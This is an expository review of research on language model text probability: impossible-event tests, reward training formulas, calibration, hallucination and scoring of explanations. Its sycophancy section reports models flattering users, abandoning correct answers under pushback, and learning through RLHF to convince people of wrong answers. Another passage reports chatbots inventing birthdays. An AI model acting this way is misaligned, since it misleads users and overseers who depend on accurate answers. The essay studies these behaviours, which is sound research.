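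These results don't show what the models had learned, because possible events are usually also ordinary and described in related words. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) set out to separate these three properties in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*. The title alludes to Holmes's rule that once you eliminate the impossible, whatever remains, however improbable, must be the truth. A score that ranks impossible events above improbable ones can't be used to apply this rule.

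The researchers call an event possible if it could literally happen. Their impossible sentences all describe an object doing something only a living being can do. An event is typical if it is the sort of thing that usually happens, and they measured this by people's ratings of plausibility. A word is related to its sentence if it belongs to the same topic, and they measured this by statistically comparing the contexts in which words appear.

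One test sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the". The ending "doctor" is possible, typical and related. "Patient" is possible and related but not typical, and "guest" is possible but neither typical nor related. "Medication" is impossible but related, and "stamp" is impossible and unrelated. Each pair has a possible sentence and an impossible one, and a model scores a point if it gives the possible one a higher probability. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among 40 base models, from families including Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen and Mistral, on 154 English pairs of each kind.

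| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor (typical, related) | Stamp (unrelated) | 95.5–100 |
| Doctor (typical, related) | Medication (related) | 85.8–98.1 |
| Patient (atypical, related) | Stamp (unrelated) | 87.1–98.7 |
| Patient (atypical, related) | Medication (related) | 69.0–79.4 |
| Guest (atypical, unrelated) | Stamp (unrelated) | 68.4–84.5 |
| Guest (atypical, unrelated) | Medication (related) | 16.8–42.6 |

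On the last kind of pair, every model did worse than chance. In another pair of this kind, about a car that gets a parking ticket, the models gave "by the brake" a higher probability than "by the explorer". On 57 Mandarin pairs of the same kind, the models trained on Mandarin scored between 22 and 50 per cent.

The last two rows differ only in the impossible word. The models usually preferred the possible sentence when that word was unrelated, like "stamp", so they have some tendency to favour possible events. A related word, like "medication", outweighed this tendency. The models also favoured common words over rare ones, but relatedness still mattered when Michaelov and colleagues controlled for frequency and typicality.

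A text predictor would come to rely on relatedness because writers mostly stay on topic. People do something similar. Michaelov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants read about a visit to an art museum that involved waiting in a long "painting" or "toothbrush". The two words make equally little sense there, but the participants' reactions suggested that they expected "painting" more.

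Larger models did no better on the hardest pairs. In the Pythia family, accuracy on pairs like "doctor" and "medication" rose from 61 per cent for the model with 14 million parameters to 93 per cent for the one with 6.9 billion. On the hardest pairs, like "guest" and "medication", it went from 30 to 28 per cent. Gemma 2 9B scored 17 per cent on these pairs, the lowest of all 40 models, while the older and slightly smaller Gemma 7B scored 41. Michaelov and colleagues suspect that more training data makes models depend more on relatedness. But none of the models they tested had more than 14 billion parameters, so the pattern might not hold for much larger ones.

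The test covers only one kind of impossibility. A reader can sometimes read such a sentence figuratively, although people did rate the impossible English sentences as less plausible. The test also covers only base models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot would reply if asked whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

Language models seem to represent the difference between possible and impossible events even where their text probabilities get it wrong. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations for pairs of sentences from *Shades of Zero* and averaged the differences. The results were directions in the model's activation space, much like the truth directions other researchers have found. The team then tested the directions on difficult pairs in which the nonsensical sentence had the more closely related word, such as research funded by a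 "microscope" rather than a "traveler". In models with at least two billion parameters, the directions reliably separated these pairs, while text probability systematically ranked the nonsensical sentence higher.

Text probability did well on a different kind of difficult pair, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher". Both sentences contain the same words, so the words in one are no more closely related than the words in the other.

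Lepori and colleagues also used Gemma 2 9B to predict how many people would call an event possible. Five per cent of people called it possible that someone was about to "clean a cloud". The prediction based on the model's internal directions was 9 per cent, and the one based on text probability was 57 per cent. For "stay awake for 5 years", the figure was again 5 per cent, while the directions predicted 25 per cent and text probability predicted 60 per cent.

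### Popular falsehoods and improbable answers

Hardly anyone believes in the impossible events those sentences describe. *TruthfulQA* (2021) instead uses questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, such as the belief that we use only a tenth of our brains. A model trained on what people write will learn such false answers too, which the researchers called "imitative falsehoods". The models of the time were much less truthful than people. Larger models were also less likely than smaller ones to answer correctly, which *Inverse Scaling* (2023) attributes to unwanted imitation of the training text.

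The same would happen with text from the village that believes in a hidden spring. The models in the 2021 study were mostly base models, so the result is weak evidence about current chatbots, which have had post-training.

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) examined the opposite case, where the correct answer is improbable text. "Autoregression" means predicting each token from the ones before it. The paper predicted that models would make more mistakes in such cases, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer. When GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher, it got 51 per cent of the messages right if the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent if it was an improbable sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

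Bayes' theorem suggests how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has narrowed a coded message to two candidate sentences. The coded letters fit the correct sentence nine times better than the wrong one, but the wrong one is twenty times more probable as English. The odds on the correct sentence are then 9/20, or 0.45 to 1, so the model will probably write the wrong one. If it decodes more carefully, so that the letters fit the correct sentence a thousand times better, the odds rise to 1,000/20, or 50 to 1. Working step by step should therefore reduce the effect, though some of it should remain as long as the model makes mistakes.

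*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found a similar effect in o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers. The tests used ciphers and three other tasks, such as reversing a list of words. o1 often did better than earlier models, but its accuracy on the ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. GPT-4 and o1 had both gone through post-training, so the effect of probability on accuracy isn't confined to base models.

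More recent models make few mistakes on at least one simple task of this kind. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters. They were right 80.3 per cent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 per cent of the time with a high level of reasoning, and two Claude models made no mistakes either way. The study doesn't compare probable answers with improbable ones, so we can't tell from it whether the models' remaining mistakes tend towards probable text. But when a model is wrong less than once in a hundred attempts, the probability of the answer can't affect its accuracy much.

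### When the familiar text is the true one

Most of these results fit a simple account, in which a language model assigns higher probability to whichever text is more like what people usually write in that context. On this account, the more probable text is true only when the true text is also the more familiar one.

Text can be familiar to a model even if those exact words were not in its training data. Counting word sequences failed on the events in *Shades of Zero*, and a small model did well on BrainBench although the test's abstracts were not in its training data. The models must have learned broader regularities, such as which things cool a drink or which results tend to follow from an experiment.

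Text probability is well suited to BrainBench because both versions of an abstract cover the same topic and share most of their words. They differ mainly in how well their results fit earlier research, which is usually a good guide to new results. If this is right, models should do worst on findings that overturn earlier ones. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) offers some indirect support by linking high perplexity in papers to surprise and later influence. Some of the most valuable true findings are evidently improbable as text, much as Peirce would have expected.

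The account also explains why larger models do better on some tests but not on others. A larger model is better at predicting what people usually write, so its scores should rise where the usual text is true, as with "doctor" and "medication", and stay the same or fall where it is false, as with "guest" and "medication" or the questions in *TruthfulQA*. Models fail in a similar way when they give "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in".

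In the cipher task, the correct answer doesn't depend on what people usually write. A model's preference for common text makes it more accurate when the hidden message is an ordinary sentence and less accurate otherwise. This effect shrinks as the model gets better at decoding the letters.

Pairs like "guest" and "stamp" are harder to explain. Neither word is typical or related, yet the models preferred the possible sentence 68 to 85 per cent of the time. Perhaps they had learned that people, not objects, discover things. That is also a regularity in text, but if every regularity counts as familiarity, then familiarity can explain almost any success after the fact. It is more useful for predicting failures, which are more likely when a false text is closer to the topic, or more widely repeated, than the true one.

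Competing explanations can easily differ in how closely they are associated with the topic. Rain, for example, is closely associated with wet lawns. If the water had come from a leaking fish tank left on the grass, a base model might well give "it rained" a higher text probability, just as the models gave a higher probability to the brake than to the explorer. Comparing only explanations that are equally close to the topic, such as a sprinkler and a garden hose, would make the test fairer, but it would exclude the fish tank, which is the true explanation in this case.

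## How later training changes a model's probabilities

Many tests of text probability use base models, but someone who asks a chatbot why the lawn is wet gets an answer from a post-trained model. A base model's probabilities estimate how often a piece of text would follow the prompt in writing like its training data. Post-training usually begins with example conversations, which the model learns to predict, so its probabilities now estimate which replies such conversations contain. The model then writes its own answers, and developers give each one a score, called a reward, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. After this, an answer can be probable because it scored well, even if people rarely write it.

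### Base probability times reward

A model trained on reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with, and look for the probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving away. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(P_new / P_base) must be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

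P_new(answer | prompt) = P_base(answer | prompt) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Physicists and control theorists knew this exponential form long before, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

Suppose a base model gives the rain explanation a probability of 0.6 and the sprinkler explanation 0.4. The sprinkler did run, and β is 0.5. One developer rewards only the correct answer. Another rewards answers that raters approve of, and most of the raters think it rained.

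| | Base probability | Reward for being correct | New probability | Reward for approval | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Sprinkler | 0.4 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

For the first developer, the sprinkler's weight is 0.4 × exp(1/0.5) = 2.96, while rain keeps its weight of 0.6. Dividing 2.96 by the total of 3.56 gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.83. For the second developer, the weights are 0.6 × exp(0.8/0.5) = 2.97 for rain and 0.4 × exp(0.3/0.5) = 0.73 for the sprinkler, which gives rain a probability of 0.80. Both cases use the same formula, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that only the source of the reward differs.

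The result also depends on β, which the developer chooses. If the first developer had set β to 0.25, the model's probability for the sprinkler would have been 0.97, and if β had been 5, only 0.45. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer that the starting model could produce. The evidence about the lawn does not change with β, so 0.83 is not the probability that the sprinkler ran.

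The formula looks like Bayes' theorem, and *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. The result is a real posterior only if the starting probabilities are real priors and exp(reward/β) is proportional to the likelihood. With β at 1, for example, the reward for each explanation would have to be the logarithm of P(E|H), up to a constant, which is a different quantity from approval or correctness. Using the earlier likelihoods of 0.02 for rain and 0.9 for the sprinkler, that reward would raise the sprinkler's probability from 0.4 to 0.97.

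Multiplication also can't raise the probability of an explanation that the starting model never gives, and it may do little for one that the model rarely gives. Suppose dew was the true cause and had a base probability of 0.001. With a reward of 1 for dew, 0 for its rivals and β at 0.5, its probability would rise only to about 0.007. A smaller β would raise it much further in theory, but training uses only the answers the model writes, and dew would turn up about once in a thousand attempts. Practical training methods also only approximate the formula.

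### Rewarding what people approve of

People can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a second model. This reward model predicts which answers people prefer. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It can make a model more truthful when the raters know the facts, and developers have used it to reduce common misconceptions. If raters know there is no hidden spring under the village, RLHF should make the model less likely to give the spring as an explanation.

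People also like answers that agree with them. A model is sycophantic if it flatters its users or adopts their views. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers 9 per cent higher in quality than other answers and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

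In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured accuracy and approval for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which they created by giving the model different instructions. These included an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, a strongly sycophantic one, and a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9 per cent of the time, the baseline 59.6 per cent and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7 per cent. Yet people who discussed policy questions or drafted emails with the objective version found it less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the baseline on these measures, so people seem to have disliked disagreement more than they enjoyed extra flattery. The accuracy figures and the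 ratings come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show that anyone preferred a particular false answer to a true one.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested that more directly by giving people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, the model was no better at answering questions about long passages or at writing programs, but it was better at convincing people that it was right. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on the reading task and 18.3 per cent on the programming task. The model is now old and the raters had little time, but the problem should get worse as answers become harder to check.

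Sycophancy may begin before RLHF. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three open models, using versions the developers had saved after each stage of training. After training on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' opinions 71.6 per cent of the time as a base model, 79.6 per cent after the example conversations, 81.8 per cent after preference training and 93.5 per cent after a final stage that rewarded checkable answers. However, the example conversations may include replies written by earlier chatbots, so human approval could still have had an indirect effect.

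*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they counted only changed answers. A model changes its answer when a suggestion outweighs the lead its original answer had, so a model can change less often just because it was more certain to begin with. The paper therefore measures the lead as a difference in log-probability. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 and a wrong option, B, 0.1. The lead is log(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. If adding "I think the answer is B" to the prompt changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the lead falls to 0.22. The model still gives the same answer, but the suggestion has removed most of its lead.

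Tests of 13 versions of open models revealed two kinds of sycophancy. Every base model already shifted towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted more if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. That is partly reasonable, because a professor's opinion is evidence. Giving in to a bare objection is harder to defend. When the user only said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept their answers, while every post-trained version dropped correct answers more often than its base model. If the objection named another option, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers almost as readily as loosely held ones.

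These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, whose base models changed between 59 and 78 per cent of their correct answers after a rebuttal. But those rebuttals escalated to include justifications and citations, so the claims in them may have caused the changes. Newer commercial models still abandon correct positions when users persist. In *SPINE* (2026), every model tested did so more often as the conversation went on, although GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 were more resistant than the other commercial models.

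Human ratings seem to depend at least as much on how agreeable and convincing an explanation is as on its loveliness, the understanding it would give if it were true. Loveliness may play some part, since an explanation that accounts for more can also be more satisfying to read. But "it rained" would explain the lawn equally well whoever suggested it, and a sycophantic model still assigns it a higher probability once the user has proposed it. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that reading an argument for a wrong answer led people to rate that answer as more plausible on average, while reading an argument for a right answer lowered its rating. Right answers may have had little room to rise, but that doesn't explain why they fell. If the ratings had measured understanding, a supporting argument should have helped the right answers too.

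### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model without asking people to judge its answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against tests, and gives a reward if the result is correct. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a reward model based on human preferences. They trained the same small base model, Qwen3-4B, on 5,000 prompts in each run, and changed only which prompts and which reward they used. All scores in the table are percentages.

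| Training | Mathematics | Code | Science | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 58.5 | 43.4 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics problems, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 43.4 | 29.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 38.9 | 35.1 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 61.2 |

Training on checked mathematics raised accuracy in mathematics and also improved accuracy in code. Better formatting doesn't fully explain the gain in mathematics, because the share of problems with reasoning errors fell from 26.6 to 19.6 per cent. The reward model did almost as well without any reference answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that a good model of human preferences may already have picked up some signs of correct reasoning.

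The science column is the closest to explanation, and the two runs with checked answers didn't improve the model there. They did improve it in conversation, but far less than training with the reward model did. Another language model scored the conversation column by judging which of two replies was better, so the column doesn't measure truth, and a convincing false explanation could have won. None of these tests shows whether training on checkable answers makes a model more accurate about explanations that nobody can check.

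Some researchers have tried to extend the method to such cases. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions so that a program can check the model's choice. *RLPR* (2025) uses text probability as the reward, so a line of reasoning scores well if it makes a known reference answer more probable. Both methods need someone to decide in advance which answer is good. A developer could use them with solved cases, such as illnesses confirmed by a test, but the model would still have to generalise from these to unsolved ones.

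### Calibration before and after

A model is calibrated if claims it gives a 70 per cent probability are true about 70 per cent of the time. In OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, the base model's probabilities for the options in multiple-choice questions matched how often those options were correct, but the match was much worse after reinforcement learning.

Multiple-choice questions are a special case because the whole answer is one letter. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested answers in free text. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that different wordings of one claim, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", counted together. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. In more than 650 experiments with models from the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families,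 base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with fewer than a billion parameters.

Their explanation is that training on text removes easy mistakes. Imagine a set of questions with two possible answers each, on which a model is 70 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time. Its average loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

−0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 ≈ 1.004 bits

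Lowering its confidence to 60 per cent would reduce the loss to about 0.971 bits, so training should push the model to do that, provided it can predict its own confidence. This calibrates a model to text like its training data. A base model trained in the village with the hidden spring would be calibrated to what the villagers say, so the good results on trivia and school mathematics don't show how well calibrated it would be on disputed causes.

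Reward training has no such effect. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a Mistral model. The base version and one trained further on example conversations were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers was much worse. Training on correctness has also worsened calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), it made Qwen3-8B more accurate but increased a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems from 0.312 to 0.362. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that models trained to follow instructions were significantly worse calibrated than base models, whether or not the prompt used a chat format.

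The reward formula shows why even a perfect correctness reward would do this. If a base model's probabilities match the posteriors from the three-cause calculation (0.93 for the sprinkler, 0.06 for rain and 0.01 for a burst pipe) and it answers by sampling, it will be wrong about 13 per cent of the time, because it sometimes says "rain" when the sprinkler ran and the other way round. The average reward for saying "sprinkler" is 0.93. With β at 0.5, training raises the sprinkler's probability to 0.99, and the error rate falls to about 8 per cent. The model is more accurate because it gives the most probable answer more often, but it is now overconfident in that answer. It still ranks the causes correctly, so the overconfidence matters mainly to someone who needs the probability itself.

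Developers can train for calibration separately. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) sets aside two special tokens, uses their relative probability as the model's confidence, and trains the model so that this confidence matches how often its answers are right. This improved both accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), calibration usually suffers because developers optimise what they measure, and they generally don't measure calibration.

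### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that good calibration guarantees that a base model will make some plausible but false statements, which they call hallucinations. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

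Their proof turns a language model into a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid ones and errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. A calibrated model that rarely produced errors would have to give most of them a low probability, so it would do well on this test. It follows that if the model does badly on the test, it must also produce errors:

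error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model's own output falls above the threshold and how often the training text does. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ because it predicts text very poorly.

Birthdays are the clearest case, because no pattern connects a person to a date. Suppose that 20 per cent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears only once. Alan Turing estimated the chance that the next item in a sample will be new as roughly the share of items seen exactly once so far. So about 20 per cent of further birthday statements should concern people whose birthdays were not in the training text, and the model can only guess among 365 dates for them. Kalai and colleagues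 conclude that a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Their full bound subtracts a few corrections, one of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is 0.12 for a million examples, more than half of the 20 per cent, but only 0.015 for a hundred million.

The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors, so a model trained on real text should do worse. The bound also builds on Kalai and Vempala's 2024 paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this paper counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the distribution of documents, regardless of whether it is true. By this definition, a model that repeated the story of the hidden spring would not be hallucinating.

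The birthday bound is less discouraging for abduction because the causes of wet lawns follow patterns. A model can use these patterns to infer a cause much more accurately than it could guess a stranger's birthday. It will probably still be wrong sometimes, and it would be useful for its answers to indicate when they are uncertain.

Kalai and colleagues argue that current tests discourage models from saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for that response and one gives partial credit. If a wrong answer also scores zero, guessing can only help, even when the chance of being right is 1 in 365. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points. Someone who considers only three causes of the wet lawn and gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.93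 should answer, because the expected score is 0.93 − 0.07 × 9 = 0.30. If they also consider dew, and the best explanation then has a probability of only 0.65, the expected score of answering is −2.5 and they should say "I don't know".

The 2026 blog post *Paper close reading* raises several objections, though its author read only the abstract and introduction. One is that a false answer may survive training because the person or program grading it mistakes it for a correct one, even if the model had the information to answer correctly. The findings of Wen and colleagues suggest that this happens, and a penalty for wrong answers won't help if the grader can't spot them. The author also asks why the leading models hallucinate less while their scores on these tests keep rising. When he or she tried the birthday question on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3, both replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's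 chatbot still invented dates, but it stopped when the prompt explicitly allowed it to reply that it didn't know.

Hallucination has evidently decreased despite the reward for guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reported that GPT-5 hallucinated much less than earlier models, especially when reasoning, but still did so. In the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study in which the newest models hardly ever invented references, but sycophancy had become worse. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that hallucination is inevitable after post-training, since a model can give up calibration and decline to answer. Their argument about grading is best read as one explanation of why hallucination persists.

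### When the model reasons first

Many current models write out a line of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the final answer then depends on which reasoning the model happened to sample. To get the probability of the answer given only the prompt, one has to add up all the routes to it:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, reasoning), summed over every possible line of reasoning

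Suppose a model notices in 70 per cent of its attempts that rain would have wet the street, and gives the sprinkler a probability of 0.98. In the other 30 per cent it overlooks the street and gives the sprinkler 0.05. The overall probability of the sprinkler is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.70, but the probability at the end of any single attempt is either 0.98 or 0.05. That final probability mostly reflects whether the answer follows from the reasoning already written, and it can be close to one even if the reasoning is wrong.

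Sampling many attempts and counting the answers gives each answer's overall probability, but this may not be calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first. On school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than that accuracy would justify. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on school problems but overconfident on harder ones.

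This fits their explanation that a model can be calibrated only if it can predict how its answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. On a hard problem it can't, because it has to reason to reach an answer. They tested this by training small additions to several Qwen models to predict that distribution from the question alone. The models tended to be well calibrated where the prediction was easy to learn, and less so where it was hard.

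## Choosing among explanations with model scores

There are several ways to use a language model to score a fixed list of explanations for the wet lawn, such as rain, the sprinkler and a burst pipe. In the table, E is the evidence and H is one of the explanations. Quotation marks inside a probability mean that it is the probability of a piece of text.

| Method | What goes into the prompt | Score for each explanation |
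|---|---|---|
| Forward scoring | The evidence | P("H" \| "E") |
| Reverse scoring | One explanation | P("E" \| "H") |
| Bayesian scoring | One explanation | P("E" \| "H") × P(H), divided by the sum of these products for the whole list |
| True-or-false question | The evidence and one explanation | The probability that the next token is "true" |
| Stated percentage | The evidence and the whole list | The number the model writes |
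| Repeated sampling | The evidence | The share of sampled answers that give this explanation |

### Scoring the explanation or the evidence

Forward scoring compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the text of each explanation. These probabilities also depend on length, wording and how often people write about each cause. The mutual-information correction for wording removes the prior as well.

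Reverse scoring, which Holtzman and colleagues tried on COPA, puts each explanation in the prompt and computes the text probability of the observation, "the lawn is wet but the street is dry", as a continuation. This makes the explanation's own length and wording matter less. The score is a stand-in for a likelihood, P(E|H), so like the mutual-information correction it doesn't account for how common each cause is.

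A model's score can also be a poor estimate of how probable an explanation makes the evidence. People rarely state obvious consequences, so a writer has little reason to follow "the sprinkler ran all night" with "the lawn was wet", and the model may give that continuation a low score. Scores also unfairly favor explanations that share words with the evidence. An explanation that only restates the evidence, such as "something wet the lawn but not the street", may well score higher than every real cause.

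Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations*, tried reverse scoring on a test called αNLI, or ART. Each item has a beginning ("it was a very hot summer day"), an outcome ("he felt much better") and two candidates for what happened in between. In this example, the man either drank a glass of ice-cold water or decided to run in the heat. Of the three models tested, all now old, GPT-3 picked the right candidate 67.5 per cent of the time, GPT-Neo 57.5 per cent and BART, a small model, 51.0 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

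### Adding a prior

To turn their likelihoods into posteriors, Zhao and colleagues gave every candidate the same prior, because the beginning of a story gives no information about which candidate is true. Equal priors do little harm if the candidates are about equally common. For the wet lawn, they would give the sprinkler a posterior of 0.52, the burst pipe 0.47 and rain 0.01, whereas the priors from the three-cause calculation gave the burst pipe a posterior of only 0.01.

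The model could supply the prior too, as the text probability of each explanation before any evidence. But then the product is

P("H") × P("E" | "H") = P("H, E")

which is the text probability of a passage that gives the explanation first and the evidence second. A Bayesian score made entirely of text probabilities is therefore still a text probability, and the length and wording of the explanation matter again. A better prior for the sprinkler would come from the settings on its timer.

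If text probabilities obeyed Bayes' theorem, this product would rank the explanations in the same order as forward scoring. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested whether they do in base models with up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, the hypotheses are that a speaker's favourite author is William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is "I prefer reading social observers." For any two hypotheses, the theorem requires that

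log [P(H₁|E) / P(H₂|E)] − log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] = log [P(E|H₁) / P(E|H₂)]

The left side is how far the evidence moved the odds, and the right side is how far it should have moved them. The researchers computed both sides from text probabilities, for 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and earlier conversation. The correlation between the two sides was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen model about a hundred times as large. Even in the best models, about a quarter of the shifts went in the wrong direction.

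The shifts were also too small in every model, averaging 0.30 to 0.48 of the required size. In the lawn example, the evidence favours the sprinkler over rain by 0.9 to 0.02, or 45 to 1. The larger Llama model's average shift was 0.46 of the required size, so the odds would move by a factor of 45^0.46, or about 6. The sprinkler would end up about twice as probable as rain, when it should be fifteen times as probable. The shortfall was greater when the evidence was less probable as text, so part of it may come from the choice of sentences. Imran and colleagues caution that text probability may be a poor proxy for whatever guides a model's actions.

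### Training a model to choose

Zhao and colleagues tried to improve on ready-made models without telling them which explanations people had labelled as right. Their method, LiPoR, uses the fact that explanations often exclude one another. They first trained BART to maximise

log Σ P(outcome | beginning, explanation) × P(explanation), summed over the candidates

This training makes the outcome more probable given the candidates as a group. By itself it raised accuracy on αNLI only from 51.0 to 57.4 per cent, because the model came to treat both candidates as equally good. LiPoR therefore subtracts a penalty:

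λ × max(entropy of the posterior, ln m)

Here m is the number of right explanations for each item, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Entropy is zero when one explanation has all the probability and highest when all of them have equal shares. On αNLI m is 1, so ln m is 0 and any entropy adds to the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy rose to 71.6 per cent, which was higher than GPT-3's but lower than the 85.6 per cent reached by a model trained on human labels.

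The penalty is the same whichever explanation scores highest, so it can't train the model to pick the right one, though it can strengthen any preference it already has. It also makes the resulting probabilities poor posteriors. Once dew is included as an explanation for the wet lawn, dew should have a probability of 0.65 and the sprinkler 0.33, but the penalty favours moving all the probability to one of them.

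LiPoR was sometimes less decisive than the model trained on labels. In one item, Mike doesn't study for a test and the teacher is very disappointed. The model trained on labels gave all the probability to "Mike was normally a good student" and none to "Everyone in class failed the test except for Mike". LiPoR gave each explanation half, which seems more sensible.

### Scoring the qualities of an argument

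IBE-Eval is closer to Lipton's idea that lovely explanations tend to be true. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues designed it for questions with two possible causes or effects (*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, 2024). GPT-3.5 or a Llama 2 model writes an argument for each answer in steps such as "if the sprinkler ran, then water fell on the grass". Software then measures four qualities of the argument, two of which appear in almost the same words among philosophers' standard explanatory virtues. The accuracy figures are ranges across three models and two tests, COPA and e-CARE.

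| Quality | How the software measures it | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether a logic program can derive the conclusion from the steps | 51–55 |
| Parsimony (steps) | How many steps the derivation needs | 53–67 |
| Parsimony (concepts) | How many nouns the argument adds to those in the question and answer | 57–67 |
| Coherence | How strongly each "if" supports its "then", according to a separate model | 56–66 |
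| Uncertainty | How much the argument hedges, with words like "probably" | 56–70 |
| All combined | A weighted sum, with weights fitted to a small set of solved examples | 70–77 |

When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to pick the better of the two arguments, it was right 43 to 63 per cent of the time; guessing would give 50 per cent. People scored 90 to 100 per cent, but the people tested were the researchers themselves.

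Consistency hardly helped, because the models could write a valid argument for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. But arguments for wrong answers took 6 per cent more steps on average and added 10 per cent more new concepts.

Hedging was the best predictor of a wrong answer. This weakens the comparison with Lipton, because a few hedges don't change how much understanding an explanation would give if it were true. Hedging more likely reflects the model's uncertainty about the answer, in which case IBE-Eval is partly an indirect measure of that uncertainty.

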